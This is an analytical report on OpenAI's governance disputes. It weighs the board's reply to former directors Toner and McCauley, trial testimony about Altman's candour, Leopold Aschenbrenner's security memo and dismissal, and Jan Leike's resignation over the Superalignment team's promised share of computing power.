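On safety, Taylor and Summers wrote that "the board is taking commensurate steps", according to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024). They mentioned OpenAI's voluntary commitments to the White House and its new Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI had announced the director-led committee two days earlier, as it began training its next model. Taylor and Summers agreed that AI needs effective regulation, and credited Altman with having "implored" lawmakers to provide it.

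### How the reply meets each claim

| Claim by the former directors | Response by the current directors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's behaviour undermined the old board's oversight of key decisions | The dismissal did not arise from concerns about safety or the pace of development | Met by a different claim |
| It also undermined oversight of internal safety protocols | The new board has created a safety committee | Met by a different claim |
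| Senior leaders complained of a culture of lying and of psychological abuse | Altman has been forthcoming and collegial in the six months since | Met by a different claim |
| The old board learned of ChatGPT from Twitter (Toner's podcast interview) | ChatGPT was a research project using a model that was already available | Answered with an explanation, not a denial |
| Altman's return to the board bodes ill | The new directors' experience of him has been good | Answered, on their own word |
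| The loss of senior safety staff bodes ill | The new board has created a safety committee | Met by a different claim |
| OpenAI has not shared WilmerHale's report | The review was thorough, and both accusers took part | Left alone |
| Self-governance cannot withstand profit incentives | OpenAI has made voluntary commitments on safety | Met by a different claim |
| Governments should regulate now | OpenAI supports regulation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Accepted in part |
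| Lawmakers should act independently of the leading companies | Altman advises the US government on AI | Left alone |

The largest gap in Taylor and Summers's reply concerns candour. Marcus noticed that they never used the word, although the old board had given a lack of candour as its reason for dismissing Altman. By his reading, they wrote about trust only when discussing whether people could trust OpenAI's software.

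The reply also affected how the press described the quarrel. Kachwala's Reuters report, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, began with the current board rejecting allegations that safety concerns had "necessitated" the dismissal. Toner and McCauley had complained more narrowly that Altman weakened the board's oversight of safety procedures. Their wording may have added to the confusion, because readers who see "safety protocols" in an article about a dismissal will probably assume that the directors feared a dangerous product.

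Taylor and Summers could not easily have answered every accusation, because a company that promises witnesses confidentiality can hardly debate what they told its lawyers. But they could have said whether the review examined Altman's statements about safety procedures, without naming anyone or disclosing the result. Neither their reply nor the published summary of the review makes this clear.

The two sides agreed less about regulation than they seemed to. Toner and McCauley wanted immediate rules for companies already selling AI. Business Insider quotes Taylor and Summers as supporting "effective regulation of artificial general intelligence". OpenAI did not claim to have built AGI in 2024, so a law limited to AGI might not have covered any of its products. Altman had asked for an international agency, but had also said he was "super nervous about regulatory overreach".

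They also implicitly disagreed about who should advise lawmakers. Taylor and Summers counted Altman's seat on an advisory board of the US Department of Homeland Security in his favour. The department had announced the board a month earlier, and its 22 members included the heads of Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Toner and McCauley had just warned lawmakers against depending on leading AI companies for advice. Officials need technical help from people who build these systems, so an advisory seat isn't evidence of regulatory capture, but it doesn't reassure anyone worried about it.

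### What the witnesses added

The testimony of 2025 and 2026 bears most directly on what Toner and McCauley wrote about Altman's conduct. According to CBS News, Toner told the jury that the directors had used the phrase "a pattern of behavior" to describe their reasons for dismissing him. Sutskever's memo had also accused Altman of habitual lying. The article's central charge therefore repeats what the directors had in writing before they voted.

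McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behaviour. She also testified that the board had heard of others "copying" his dishonesty, which would justify calling it a culture rather than one man's habit. Murati's evidence gives that charge some support from inside the management team. Khaleej Times reported that she said her concern was that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite".

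Murati's testimony fits less well with another part of the former directors' story. According to The Decoder's summary of the podcast, two managers had described Altman as unfit to lead OpenAI as its technology grew more powerful, and had spoken of psychological abuse. Murati was evidently one of the two, yet she testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive. She may have spoken more harshly in private in 2023 than under oath, as Toner suggested when she said the executives had since played down their complaints. Toner may also have conflated what Murati and Sutskever told her. The screenshots and documents the two executives sent the directors might show who used which words.

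The GPT-4 Turbo episode most clearly supports the claim about safety protocols. However, Altman made the disputed statement to Murati, not to the directors, so her evidence shows more firmly that he made a false statement about a protocol than that the board lost oversight of one.

Sutskever's memo also makes the reply's use of WilmerHale less persuasive. In it he accused Altman of lying and of the "creation of an environment not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence", according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), which reported that the directors relied on the memo in part when they voted to dismiss him. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight of the business were growing when "the stakes" for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". WilmerHale's finding about product safety can still be correct, since neither Sutskever nor McCauley was describing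 a dangerous product. But safety was part of why the directors cared about candour, and a reader of the reply could easily conclude that safety had nothing to do with the dismissal.

Some of the testimony helps Altman. Shivon Zilis named several incidents that made her doubt his candour. One was a proposal that OpenAI buy a large amount of energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. Local News Matters (2026) reported that the board knew of their interests and that neither man voted. Zilis disliked the deal because it was "super out of left field" and depended on unproven technology. Her objections are a reason to question Altman's judgement, but in this case the directors seem to have received the information they needed.

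### From one failed board to every company

Other writers drew the same general conclusion as Toner and McCauley. Meyer (2024) quoted his Fortune colleague Jeremy Kahn, who saw the OpenAI board's inability to oversee Altman as one reason "we desperately need a regulator" with the expertise to monitor these companies. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also cited the turmoil on OpenAI's board as evidence of the shortcomings of self-regulation.

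Toner and McCauley reasoned that OpenAI had the strongest safeguards, so if it could not govern itself, companies with weaker ones would not manage it either. This is a sensible way to learn from a single case, but it works only if OpenAI's safeguards were the strongest and failed for a reason that other companies share.

OpenAI's board was unusually strong on paper, but it had no routine way of checking what Altman told it. A company with a more ordinary charter might do better if its directors received safety reports directly from the staff who wrote them. OpenAI's failure is therefore good evidence that a public-spirited charter is not enough, but much weaker evidence that no internal arrangement could work.

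The cause of the failure is also in doubt. Toner and McCauley blamed profit incentives, but most of the conduct they described was Altman's alleged dishonesty, and a chief executive can mislead a board even at a charity with no commercial business. Commercial pressure might explain why someone would want to skip a safety review or launch a product quickly, but it doesn't obviously explain the complaint that Altman lied to other directors about Toner after her paper came out.

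Profit explains much better why the directors could not uphold their decision. Nadella testified that Microsoft's responsibility was to its shareholders and that he wanted to protect its investment, the largest part of which was the $10 billion it had committed that year. Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff. Many of them held OpenAI shares and stood to lose a great deal if the company collapsed. Sutskever, who voted first to remove Altman and then to bring him back, put his own stake in 2026 at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News, though nothing in his testimony shows that money influenced him. Fortune (2023) reported that Toner told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the company had used an "intimidation tactic" to get her to restore Altman.

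Microsoft's role in Altman's return is disputed. Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, claimed that Nadella was instrumental in it and in choosing the new board. Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said Microsoft was trying to stabilise OpenAI. Even on his account, a board with full legal authority had to consider that a commercial partner could hire away OpenAI's whole workforce. Other AI companies also depend on a few large investors and on employees with valuable shares, so their boards would probably face similar pressure.

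Molo tried to show that the problem had persisted under the new board. He pointed out that Altman is chief executive of both the OpenAI Foundation and the business it oversees, and asked whether he could dismiss himself. Altman first avoided a direct answer, then replied that he had "no present intent" to, according to The Mendocino Voice. The exchange was partly for show, because the Foundation's directors would make that decision. But those directors would still have to learn that something was wrong, and Altman now runs both organisations that would tell them.

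Even if self-governance fails, regulation might not do better. A regulator also depends on information from the company, and the old board lacked information more than power. Officials would have an advantage over the board only if the law let them demand documents, question employees without the chief executive's knowledge, and punish false answers. Toner and McCauley's warnings about regulatory capture suggest they saw ways a regulator could fail, but the press accounts of their article include no detailed proposal for how one would get its information.

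### From the new board to the old one

Taylor and Summers described Altman's behaviour between November 2023 and May 2024, but the former directors had complained about his earlier behaviour. Taylor and Summers's reply is relevant to that complaint only if a chief executive who is open with one board was probably open with the previous one.

Altman's candour towards Taylor and Summers is what one would expect whether or not he had deceived their predecessors, so it does little to show that he had been honest with them. He had just lost his job over a lack of candour, and for roughly the first three months WilmerHale's lawyers were reading the company's documents. Anyone in his position would have taken care to keep the new directors informed. He had also made his return conditional on a board that "would work with me", so he had reason to expect a friendlier relationship than he had had with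 Toner.

Six months of good relations are also what one would expect if Altman is right that the trouble came from misunderstandings with directors he got on badly with. They are not evidence against him, and they show that he could work well with some boards.

Taylor and Summers may also have been unable to tell whether Altman was forthcoming "on all relevant issues", just as the old directors did not know that their briefings had left out ChatGPT until it was released to the public. But the new directors were in nearly daily contact "with the company", which was presumably more contact than the old board had. If that included regular talks with staff other than Altman, they could check what he told them.

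Their claim that Altman was collegial is easier to check, because Murati was on the management team throughout those six months. She testified that his style stayed the same after he returned. Taylor and Summers may have seen only meetings where everyone behaved well, or Murati may have judged Altman by a stricter standard, but she had worked under him for years and was better placed to notice whether he had changed.

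Taylor could have explained the basis for his view when he testified under oath on 11 and 12 May 2026, but the evidence DW reported was about a takeover offer from a group led by Musk's company xAI. Summers left the board in November 2025, after US lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein (Metz, 2025, *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*).

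OpenAI's records would be better evidence than either man's recollection. The company launched GPT-4o, a major new model, in the same month as the exchange. The board's papers should show when the directors first heard of the launch, whether they saw the safety test results, and whether that information came from Altman or the people who ran the tests.

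## Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo and dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had sent some directors a memo about poor security in 2023, and that human resources had formally warned him for doing so. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking a different document. He says the company told him he would have kept his job if he had not sent the memo. OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his dismissal.

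### The memo and the warning

Aschenbrenner argued in the memo that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copied them could run the model without paying to develop it. Algorithmic secrets are training methods that would help a rival build its own model. He showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of OpenAI's leaders, and says most of them found it helpful.

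A few weeks later OpenAI suffered what Aschenbrenner called a major security incident, and he sent the memo to "a couple of board members". Within days he learned that the company's leaders were very unhappy about it. "Apparently, the board hassled leadership about security," he said. HR then gave him a warning, and he recalled an HR employee telling him that it was racist and unconstructive to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

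The blogger thezvi called that objection absurd in *OpenAI #8*. But the memo is not public, so outsiders can't judge its wording. Federal and California law forbid OpenAI to exclude workers because of their nationality, and a memo about Chinese spies could have included proposals that HR had good reason to object to. Aschenbrenner said that he probably wasn't at his "most diplomatic".

The order of events weakens this defence of HR. Some of OpenAI's leaders had already read the memo and had mostly called it helpful. If its wording was the problem, any of them could have told Aschenbrenner before he sent it to a director. He describes no complaint until the directors had it, and he says he was warned for sharing it with them. HR might not have seen the memo earlier, but some of the leaders who became unhappy presumably had.

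### Which board, and which incident

Aschenbrenner sent the memo to OpenAI's directors, not to the deployment safety board that reviewed models with Microsoft. OpenAI effectively confirmed this when its spokesperson told Business Insider, according to NDTV, that the issues he raised internally and with the board of directors were not the reason for his dismissal. The company therefore accepts that his concerns reached at least one director, which nobody has established for the Q* letter.

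Aschenbrenner has not named the directors who received the memo or given a date more exact than "last year", meaning 2023. They most likely belonged to the old board, since the new one took over only on 29 November. Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, which Sutskever led with Jan Leike. Sutskever was a director until Altman's return, but Aschenbrenner has not said whether Sutskever received the memo.

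The incident that prompted him to write is harder to identify. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. According to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of that report, the hacker took details of the company's technology from an employee forum but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff about the breach at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer information and they believed he was a private individual.

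The New York Times placed Aschenbrenner's memo after this breach and wrote that he had alluded to the breach on the podcast. CryptoSlate quoted OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, as replying that it was an incident "which we addressed and shared with our board before he joined the company". That doesn't fit his account, in which he saw an incident a few weeks after writing the memo as an employee. His own remarks support OpenAI on the date he joined. He said he left just before his "cliff", when an employee's first shares vest, normally after a year, so he probably started no earlier than about April 2023.

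There may have been a second incident that OpenAI has never disclosed. A correction at the foot of the interview transcript slightly supports this, because it withdraws an earlier link on the grounds that the linked item was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant. He might instead have heard about the early breach late, or misremembered the order of events. OpenAI's log of security incidents, with the date it told the directors about each, would show which explanation is right.

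If Bourgeois is right, the directors heard about the early breach through the ordinary route. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) also reported that executives had informed them. That counts in OpenAI's favour after the silence over ChatGPT. But the memo was about whether the company's defences were good enough, and the directors could not have judged that just from knowing that a hacker had got in.

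### What the directors did with it

There is less evidence that the directors acted on the memo than that they received it. The only evidence that they acted is one sentence from Aschenbrenner, and his "apparently" suggests that he inferred this from management's reaction or heard it from someone else. His claim is still plausible, because management knew about the memo within days and the simplest explanation is that a director asked about it.

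The directors were right to ask, but the public record does not show what they asked for, whether management answered or whether anyone checked that security had improved. Aschenbrenner complained that leaders always told him security was the top priority, then did not prioritise it when it needed serious resources. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the New York Times that the company had started investing in security "years before ChatGPT". Neither man gave a figure or a list of changes. By July 2024 Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, had joined the board and its Safety and Security Committee. His appointment shows that the board took security seriously by then, though nothing connects it to the memo.

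A director may also have revealed that Aschenbrenner sent the memo, by forwarding it or by naming him when raising it. Or management may have guessed, since it had already seen the memo. A director could have avoided most of this risk by requesting a routine report on how OpenAI protected its model weights and privately comparing it with the memo.

It is also unclear whether any director learned of the HR warning. If none did, the directors who had used Aschenbrenner's information could not have objected to his being warned for providing it. They could have prevented this by requiring HR to tell them before disciplining an employee for contacting the board.

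### The investigation and the second document

By Aschenbrenner's account, the events leading to his dismissal began with a talk with a lawyer that soon turned adversarial. The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress, artificial general intelligence (AGI), how much security AGI would need and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had done during the crisis of November 2023. Investigators spoke to a couple of his colleagues and searched his digital records, where they found that he had shared a document with three outside researchers. OpenAI then dismissed him.

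Patel briefly ran this document together with the security memo during the interview, and NDTV's summary does the same. They were separate:

| | Security memo | Brainstorming document |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Protecting weights and algorithmic secrets from theft | Preparedness, safety and security measures needed before AGI |
| Written | 2023 | Around September 2023, a couple of months after OpenAI announced the Superalignment team |
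| Readers | Colleagues, leaders, then directors | Three outside researchers, for feedback |
| OpenAI's response, as he describes it | A formal warning | Dismissal for leaking |

Aschenbrenner said sharing safety ideas with outside researchers was then "totally normal" at OpenAI. He had removed a reference to a future computing cluster before sending the document, and outsiders could not open its link to internal slides. When he pressed OpenAI to identify the confidential part, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. He answered that OpenAI had publicly given the Superalignment team a four-year planning horizon, which would end in mid-2027.

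This answer about the dates is good but incomplete, because OpenAI could publish a research deadline and still want to keep secret when it expected AGI or how it was preparing. Even so, a planning date in a document more than six months old seems a minor reason to dismiss a researcher the company had promoted a few months earlier.

According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI also said he had not been forthcoming, because at first he could not remember who had received the document. He said the company also objected that he had discussed policy with outsiders, including his view that AGI would become a government project, and cited a private message he had sent to a colleague. He may have forgotten who received the document, but an investigator could reasonably have doubted that.

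Aschenbrenner says the investigators began with his opinions and loyalties and only then found the leak. That order suggests that OpenAI wanted to dismiss him and was looking for a reason. But the company was also looking for leaks more generally. It had been advertising for an "insider risk investigator" since at least mid-January 2024, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*. The Information, which broke the news of Aschenbrenner's dismissal, reported that OpenAI had also dismissed Pavel Izmailov, a researcher on reasoning, for alleged leaking. Journalists had received a lot of inside information in November 2023, so even the question about that month could have come from someone tracing leaks, though the question about loyalty is harder to explain this way.

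### Two explanations of the dismissal

Bourgeois told the New York Times that OpenAI appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. Her published remarks do not address the HR warning or what he says the company told him when it dismissed him.

According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI's representatives told him in that conversation that the security memo was the reason "this is a firing and not a warning." Patel asked whether they meant his sending it to the board, and Aschenbrenner answered that they meant the warning he had received for it. If his account is accurate, OpenAI thought the leak alone deserved a warning, but dismissed him because he had already received one.

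Even then, OpenAI's denial might be literally true. The company says it appreciated the concerns in the memo, and it may treat them as separate from a disciplinary record that happened to involve the memo. That distinction would be reasonable if HR had warned Aschenbrenner for insulting Chinese colleagues, but if HR had warned him for writing to directors, it would make no practical difference to an employee wondering whether to do the same.

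Aschenbrenner's interests affect how far his account can be trusted. He gave up almost $1 million of equity by refusing to sign the agreement that came with it, which kept him free to speak. But he also gained from the story. In the month of the interview, he launched an investment fund and published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*, which warned about lax security at AI companies. The fund managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025, according to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025). Investors might find him more impressive if they believed OpenAI had dismissed him for warnings that were correct but early.

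Former colleagues gave Goldman mixed descriptions of Aschenbrenner. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was at OpenAI at the same time, praised his instinct to act on neglected ideas. A current OpenAI researcher said he would anger "the higher-ups, to a degree I found alarming". Several researchers also claimed that he had told the head of another AI company how many specialised chips OpenAI had, which both men deny. Goldman reports that the dismissal had nothing to do with the alleged remark, so it does not support OpenAI's case for dismissing him. The descriptions of his manner do make it more believable that HR objected to how he expressed himself.

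### A dismissal with more than one cause

By Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI dismissed him for both the leak and the memo. Sharing the brainstorming document gave OpenAI a leak to punish, but he says he would have received only a warning for it if he had not also sent the memo.

Employers ordinarily punish a second offence more severely than a first, and this is OpenAI's best defence. The practice is usually fair, but its fairness depends on the first punishment being justified. If HR was wrong to warn Aschenbrenner for contacting the directors, the company was also wrong to count that warning against him months later, even if he did break a rule by sharing the document.

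The events of November 2023 may also have motivated his dismissal. Aschenbrenner did not sign the staff letter demanding Altman's return, and The Information described him as an ally of Sutskever, who had supported his promotion. That promotion probably came after the warning, which would mean the memo had not ruined his prospects while Sutskever still backed him. The memo may have put his job at risk only when Sutskever lost influence. Aschenbrenner told the New York Times that his dismissal was politically motivated, a broader charge than retaliation for one memo.

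The law might not have protected Aschenbrenner. Employers in California can generally dismiss people for any reason the law does not forbid. The state's whistleblower law mainly protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. If such employees show that the report contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove it would have dismissed them anyway. But weak security at an AI company is not obviously illegal, so OpenAI might have acted lawfully even if everything Aschenbrenner says is true. He accepted that OpenAI had "no obligation to keep me on staff" and said he would have understood if it had openly parted ways with him over their disagreements.

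No lawsuit or ruling over his dismissal appears to have become public since 2024, and the reported testimony from Musk v. Altman does not seem to include his case. The lack of a lawsuit leaves the question open, since someone who has refused a settlement and started a successful business may not want to spend years in court over a claim that the law might not recognise.

### Evidence that would separate retaliation from discipline

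The timing is strong evidence that the memo prompted the HR warning, but weak evidence that it prompted the dismissal. HR acted within days of the directors reading the memo, whereas OpenAI dismissed him at least three months later, after a search that produced a new accusation. It would be most useful to know when the investigation into him began and what reason was recorded at the time. Tracing a particular leak to his team would have been a legitimate reason to read his files, but if the investigation began over his memo or his conduct in November, the leak would look like a pretext.

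OpenAI's treatment of other employees would be even better evidence. If sharing drafts with outside researchers "happened all the time", as Aschenbrenner said, the company's files should contain many similar cases, and it would look bad for OpenAI if those employees kept their jobs without a warning. Izmailov's case could help the company, because he lost his job for alleged leaking and nobody has reported that he wrote to the board. But The Information could not establish what either man had leaked, and the comparison would be useless if Izmailov's leak was far more serious.

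The written reasons for Aschenbrenner's warning matter more than those for his dismissal, because they would show whether OpenAI objected to the memo's language or to its recipients. He describes the warning as official, so HR probably kept a copy, but apparently neither he nor OpenAI has published it.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026 is partly comparable to Aschenbrenner's. The company suspected them of telling an outside researcher about the internal design of its models, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, and its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones. The researchers deny mishandling information and believe that OpenAI punished them for their safety work. OpenAI replied, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising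 concerns," which, taken literally, also covers Aschenbrenner's dismissal. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries the statement in full.

The 2026 dismissals are better evidence of how OpenAI treats contact with outsiders than of how it treats letters to directors. The three employees wrote to board members after losing their jobs, and the reports do not mention any earlier contact with the board. Like Aschenbrenner, they were both outspoken on safety and in touch with outside researchers, so their cases can't show whether OpenAI was punishing them for speaking out or for the outside contact. Answering that would require knowing what happened to employees who shared similar information but had never criticised the company.

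Korbak says that OpenAI gave him its reason verbally, without details, and that "nothing was put in writing", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Aschenbrenner, by contrast, says he was told exactly which memo had counted against him. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi suggests that Aschenbrenner's case may have influenced Korbak's, because the explicit explanation had made OpenAI look worse. That is speculation, and companies often have legal reasons to say little about a dismissal. But vague reasons also leave an employer without its best defence, which in Korbak's case would be a dated document describing what he did and which rule he broke.

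## Jan Leike's resignation and the departures of safety staff

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI on 14 May 2024, a month after the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner from the Superalignment team, which Leike led with Ilya Sutskever. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Sutskever had announced his departure hours earlier. Three days later, Leike wrote on X that safety had lost out to products at OpenAI and that his team had struggled to get computing power. In July 2023, OpenAI had publicly promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to the problem his team worked on. There is no public evidence that anyone told the independent directors the team was short of computing power.

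### What Leike wrote

Leike wrote that he had joined OpenAI because he thought it "would be the best place in the world to do this research", according to Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* (2024). He had disagreed with its leaders about "core priorities" for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He thought OpenAI should spend much more effort preparing for its next generations of models, including on security, monitoring and societal impact, as *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* records. "I am concerned we aren't on a trajectory to get there," he added.

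In his best-known sentence, Leike wrote that over the past years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny ..." He also wrote that over the past few months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute" (computing power). Honest employees could disagree about whether a culture has declined, but the claim about compute could be checked against OpenAI's records of who received which chips and when.

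Leike ended by telling OpenAI's employees that he was counting on them to change the culture (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). In the passages the press quoted, he described a dispute with the company's leaders and did not mention the board.

### The reply from Altman and Brockman

Altman thanked Leike for his contributions. The next day he and Greg Brockman published a longer joint statement, which Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reproduces. They wrote that OpenAI had worked hard to release GPT-4 safely and had adopted its December 2023 Preparedness Framework to make such work more systematic. They agreed that OpenAI's safety work had to keep improving "to match the stakes of each new model".

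They came closest to answering the charge about products when they said that they did not know when future systems would meet OpenAI's safety bar for release, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". They did not mention the Superalignment team, its computing power or the 20 percent promise.

Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, took the statement to mean that OpenAI would focus on testing the models it was developing and do less theoretical work on controlling much more powerful ones. That is a defensible research strategy. If Altman and Brockman believed that people learn most about safety from real systems, they could have given Leike's team fewer chips and still considered safety important. But in July 2023 OpenAI had written that its current methods "will not scale to superintelligence" and had set up the team to find new ones.

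### The promise of 20 percent

In *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, Leike and Sutskever announced that OpenAI was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". They promised that the company would dedicate this computing power "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", meaning making AI systems much smarter than people do what people intend. They called the new team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute".

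It was unclear whether OpenAI had promised the computing power to a team or to work on a problem. Leike used both descriptions in one sentence in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), saying the 20 percent was for "this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". Listeners tended to hear the simpler version, that it was for Leike's team. Introducing Leike on the 80,000 Hours podcast that summer, Wiblin said OpenAI would devote 20 percent of its computing resources to a project that Leike would oversee. Wiblin also left out the words "secured to date", which limited the promise to a share of a fixed amount. That share would become a smaller part of OpenAI's total computing power as the company bought more chips.

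For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work. They all said the team never received close to 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got far less in the company's compute budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budgets could ask for "flex" compute, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

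The team had about 25 members when OpenAI dissolved it. It published research, including experiments in using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

The same source said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20 percent. OpenAI might have meant a fifth every year, a twentieth every year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. For the same amount of computing power secured by July 2023, these readings give very different totals for what OpenAI would have owed by the time Leike left.

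| Interpretation of the promise | Units owed by mid-May 2024 | Units owed by July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | About 17 | 80 |
| 5 units every year | About 4 | 20 |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | About 1 | 20 |

The first interpretation hardly fits OpenAI's wording, since the company would have had to spend 80 percent of what it had secured. Under either of the others, a team that had received far fewer than 20 units after ten months might still have been on schedule. Kahn's sources compared the team's budget with the whole 20 percent, so their evidence does not prove that OpenAI had broken its promise by May 2024. It does show that OpenAI gave its "chief basic research bet" much less than the people working on it expected, and refused their requests for more.

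After the team was gone, OpenAI described the promise more broadly. In July 2024 Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues asked the company whether it would honour the commitment and, if not, what percentage of its computing resources went to safety research. Jason Kwon, whose legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo had allegedly been misreported by Altman, answered for OpenAI. He wrote that it would uphold its promise to allocate 20 percent to safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The article does not give the amount OpenAI had already allocated.

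Altman wrote in a post the next day that, "as we said last July", OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20 percent to safety efforts "across the entire company" (NDTV, 2024).

OpenAI had promised the chips for superintelligence alignment. It had never promised all of them to Leike and had said that many teams would contribute, but it had described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. By Altman's later description, OpenAI could count the computing power it uses to stop ChatGPT giving harmful answers, which it needs to do anyway to sell the product. It could then keep the promise without spending any more on superintelligence alignment.

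The four years run until July 2027, so even the original promise is not yet overdue. OpenAI could still show that it is keeping the promise by publishing how much compute it had secured by July 2023 and how much of that it has since used for superintelligence alignment.

### What the directors could see

Sutskever co-led the team, co-wrote the promise, and sat on the nonprofit board until Altman's return in November 2023. He therefore had at least four months to notice a shortage and tell the other directors.

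Kahn's sources disagree about how bad the shortage of computing power was by then. Five said that it got worse after the failed dismissal of Altman, while a sixth said that it had troubled the team from the beginning. If the sixth is right, Sutskever, who was then a director, probably knew of the problem at the time. The public parts of his 52-page memo are about GPT-4 Turbo and Altman's treatment of colleagues, and neither Toner nor McCauley is reported to have mentioned the team's computing power in her testimony. Sutskever may have raised it in conversation, or may have thought a few months too short a time to judge a four-year promise.

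After November the board had no member who worked on the team. By Kahn's account, Sutskever no longer had access to its work, and the team lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its share of chips. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, so at least one director may have known about the refusals, but he was also chief executive of the company making them. The other directors would have needed to hear about them from him, from Leike or from someone else at OpenAI.

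Leike was an executive and could presumably have written to Bret Taylor, the chair. It is not known whether he did.

A board could easily miss a shortfall like this one even if managers were honest. The researchers noticed it whenever a refusal stopped a planned experiment, but to the managers each refusal was an ordinary decision about scarce chips that product teams and other researchers also wanted. No single refusal broke the promise, so nobody had an event to report. The directors could learn that the DSB had approved only one of three GPT-4 enhancements by asking for a document. A document would show the shortfall only if someone had added up the allocations and compared the total with a schedule, and OpenAI apparently had no schedule.

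If the directors had asked a manager about the promise, the manager could have truthfully answered that OpenAI remained committed to it. The December 2023 safety framework would not have helped, because the reports the directors received under it covered the risks of models, not research budgets. The directors could have asked for a schedule when OpenAI made the promise, then asked for the total each quarter and had the team's leaders confirm it. Sutskever and Leike could also have written the schedule into the announcement.

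Murati, the main source of complaints about Altman, also had a part in the refusals. By Kahn's account, she was helping to run the budget that left the Superalignment team short while she told the directors about Altman's conduct. This is no reason to doubt what she said about GPT-4 Turbo, but directors who relied on her for news of safety problems would have been unlikely to hear about the team's shortage.

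### Rosie Campbell and the AGI Readiness team

OpenAI dissolved a second safety team, AGI Readiness, later in 2024. Miles Brundage, who worked on the company's readiness for AGI, announced this when he resigned and said the team's members would be moved elsewhere. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. If he was right, the leaders already agreed with his warning, but the directors might still not have known about it.

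Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, testified about the same period in May 2026, when Musk's lawyers called her to the stand. She had joined OpenAI in 2021, when it was "very research-focused" and people often talked about AGI and safety. "Over time it became more like a product-focused organization," she said, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Her team was particularly worried that a few companies would control most of the world's AI capability. OpenAI offered team members the chance to find other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. About half of the team left, according to Sarkari Forms.

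The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would also disband the Superalignment team. She or the reporter must have made a mistake, since the company had disbanded that team in May. The mistake doesn't affect the rest of her evidence.

Campbell's account of OpenAI's move towards products supports Leike's. She worked on a different team, left months later and was testifying under oath. But she will have read his posts, like nearly everyone in her field, so her evidence is not fully independent of his. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether developing AI needed massive amounts of computing power, she agreed that commercial products did, but said that such amounts were "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". OpenAI would answer that its researchers also need that computing power, and that products pay for it. Leike himself had complained of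 having too little.

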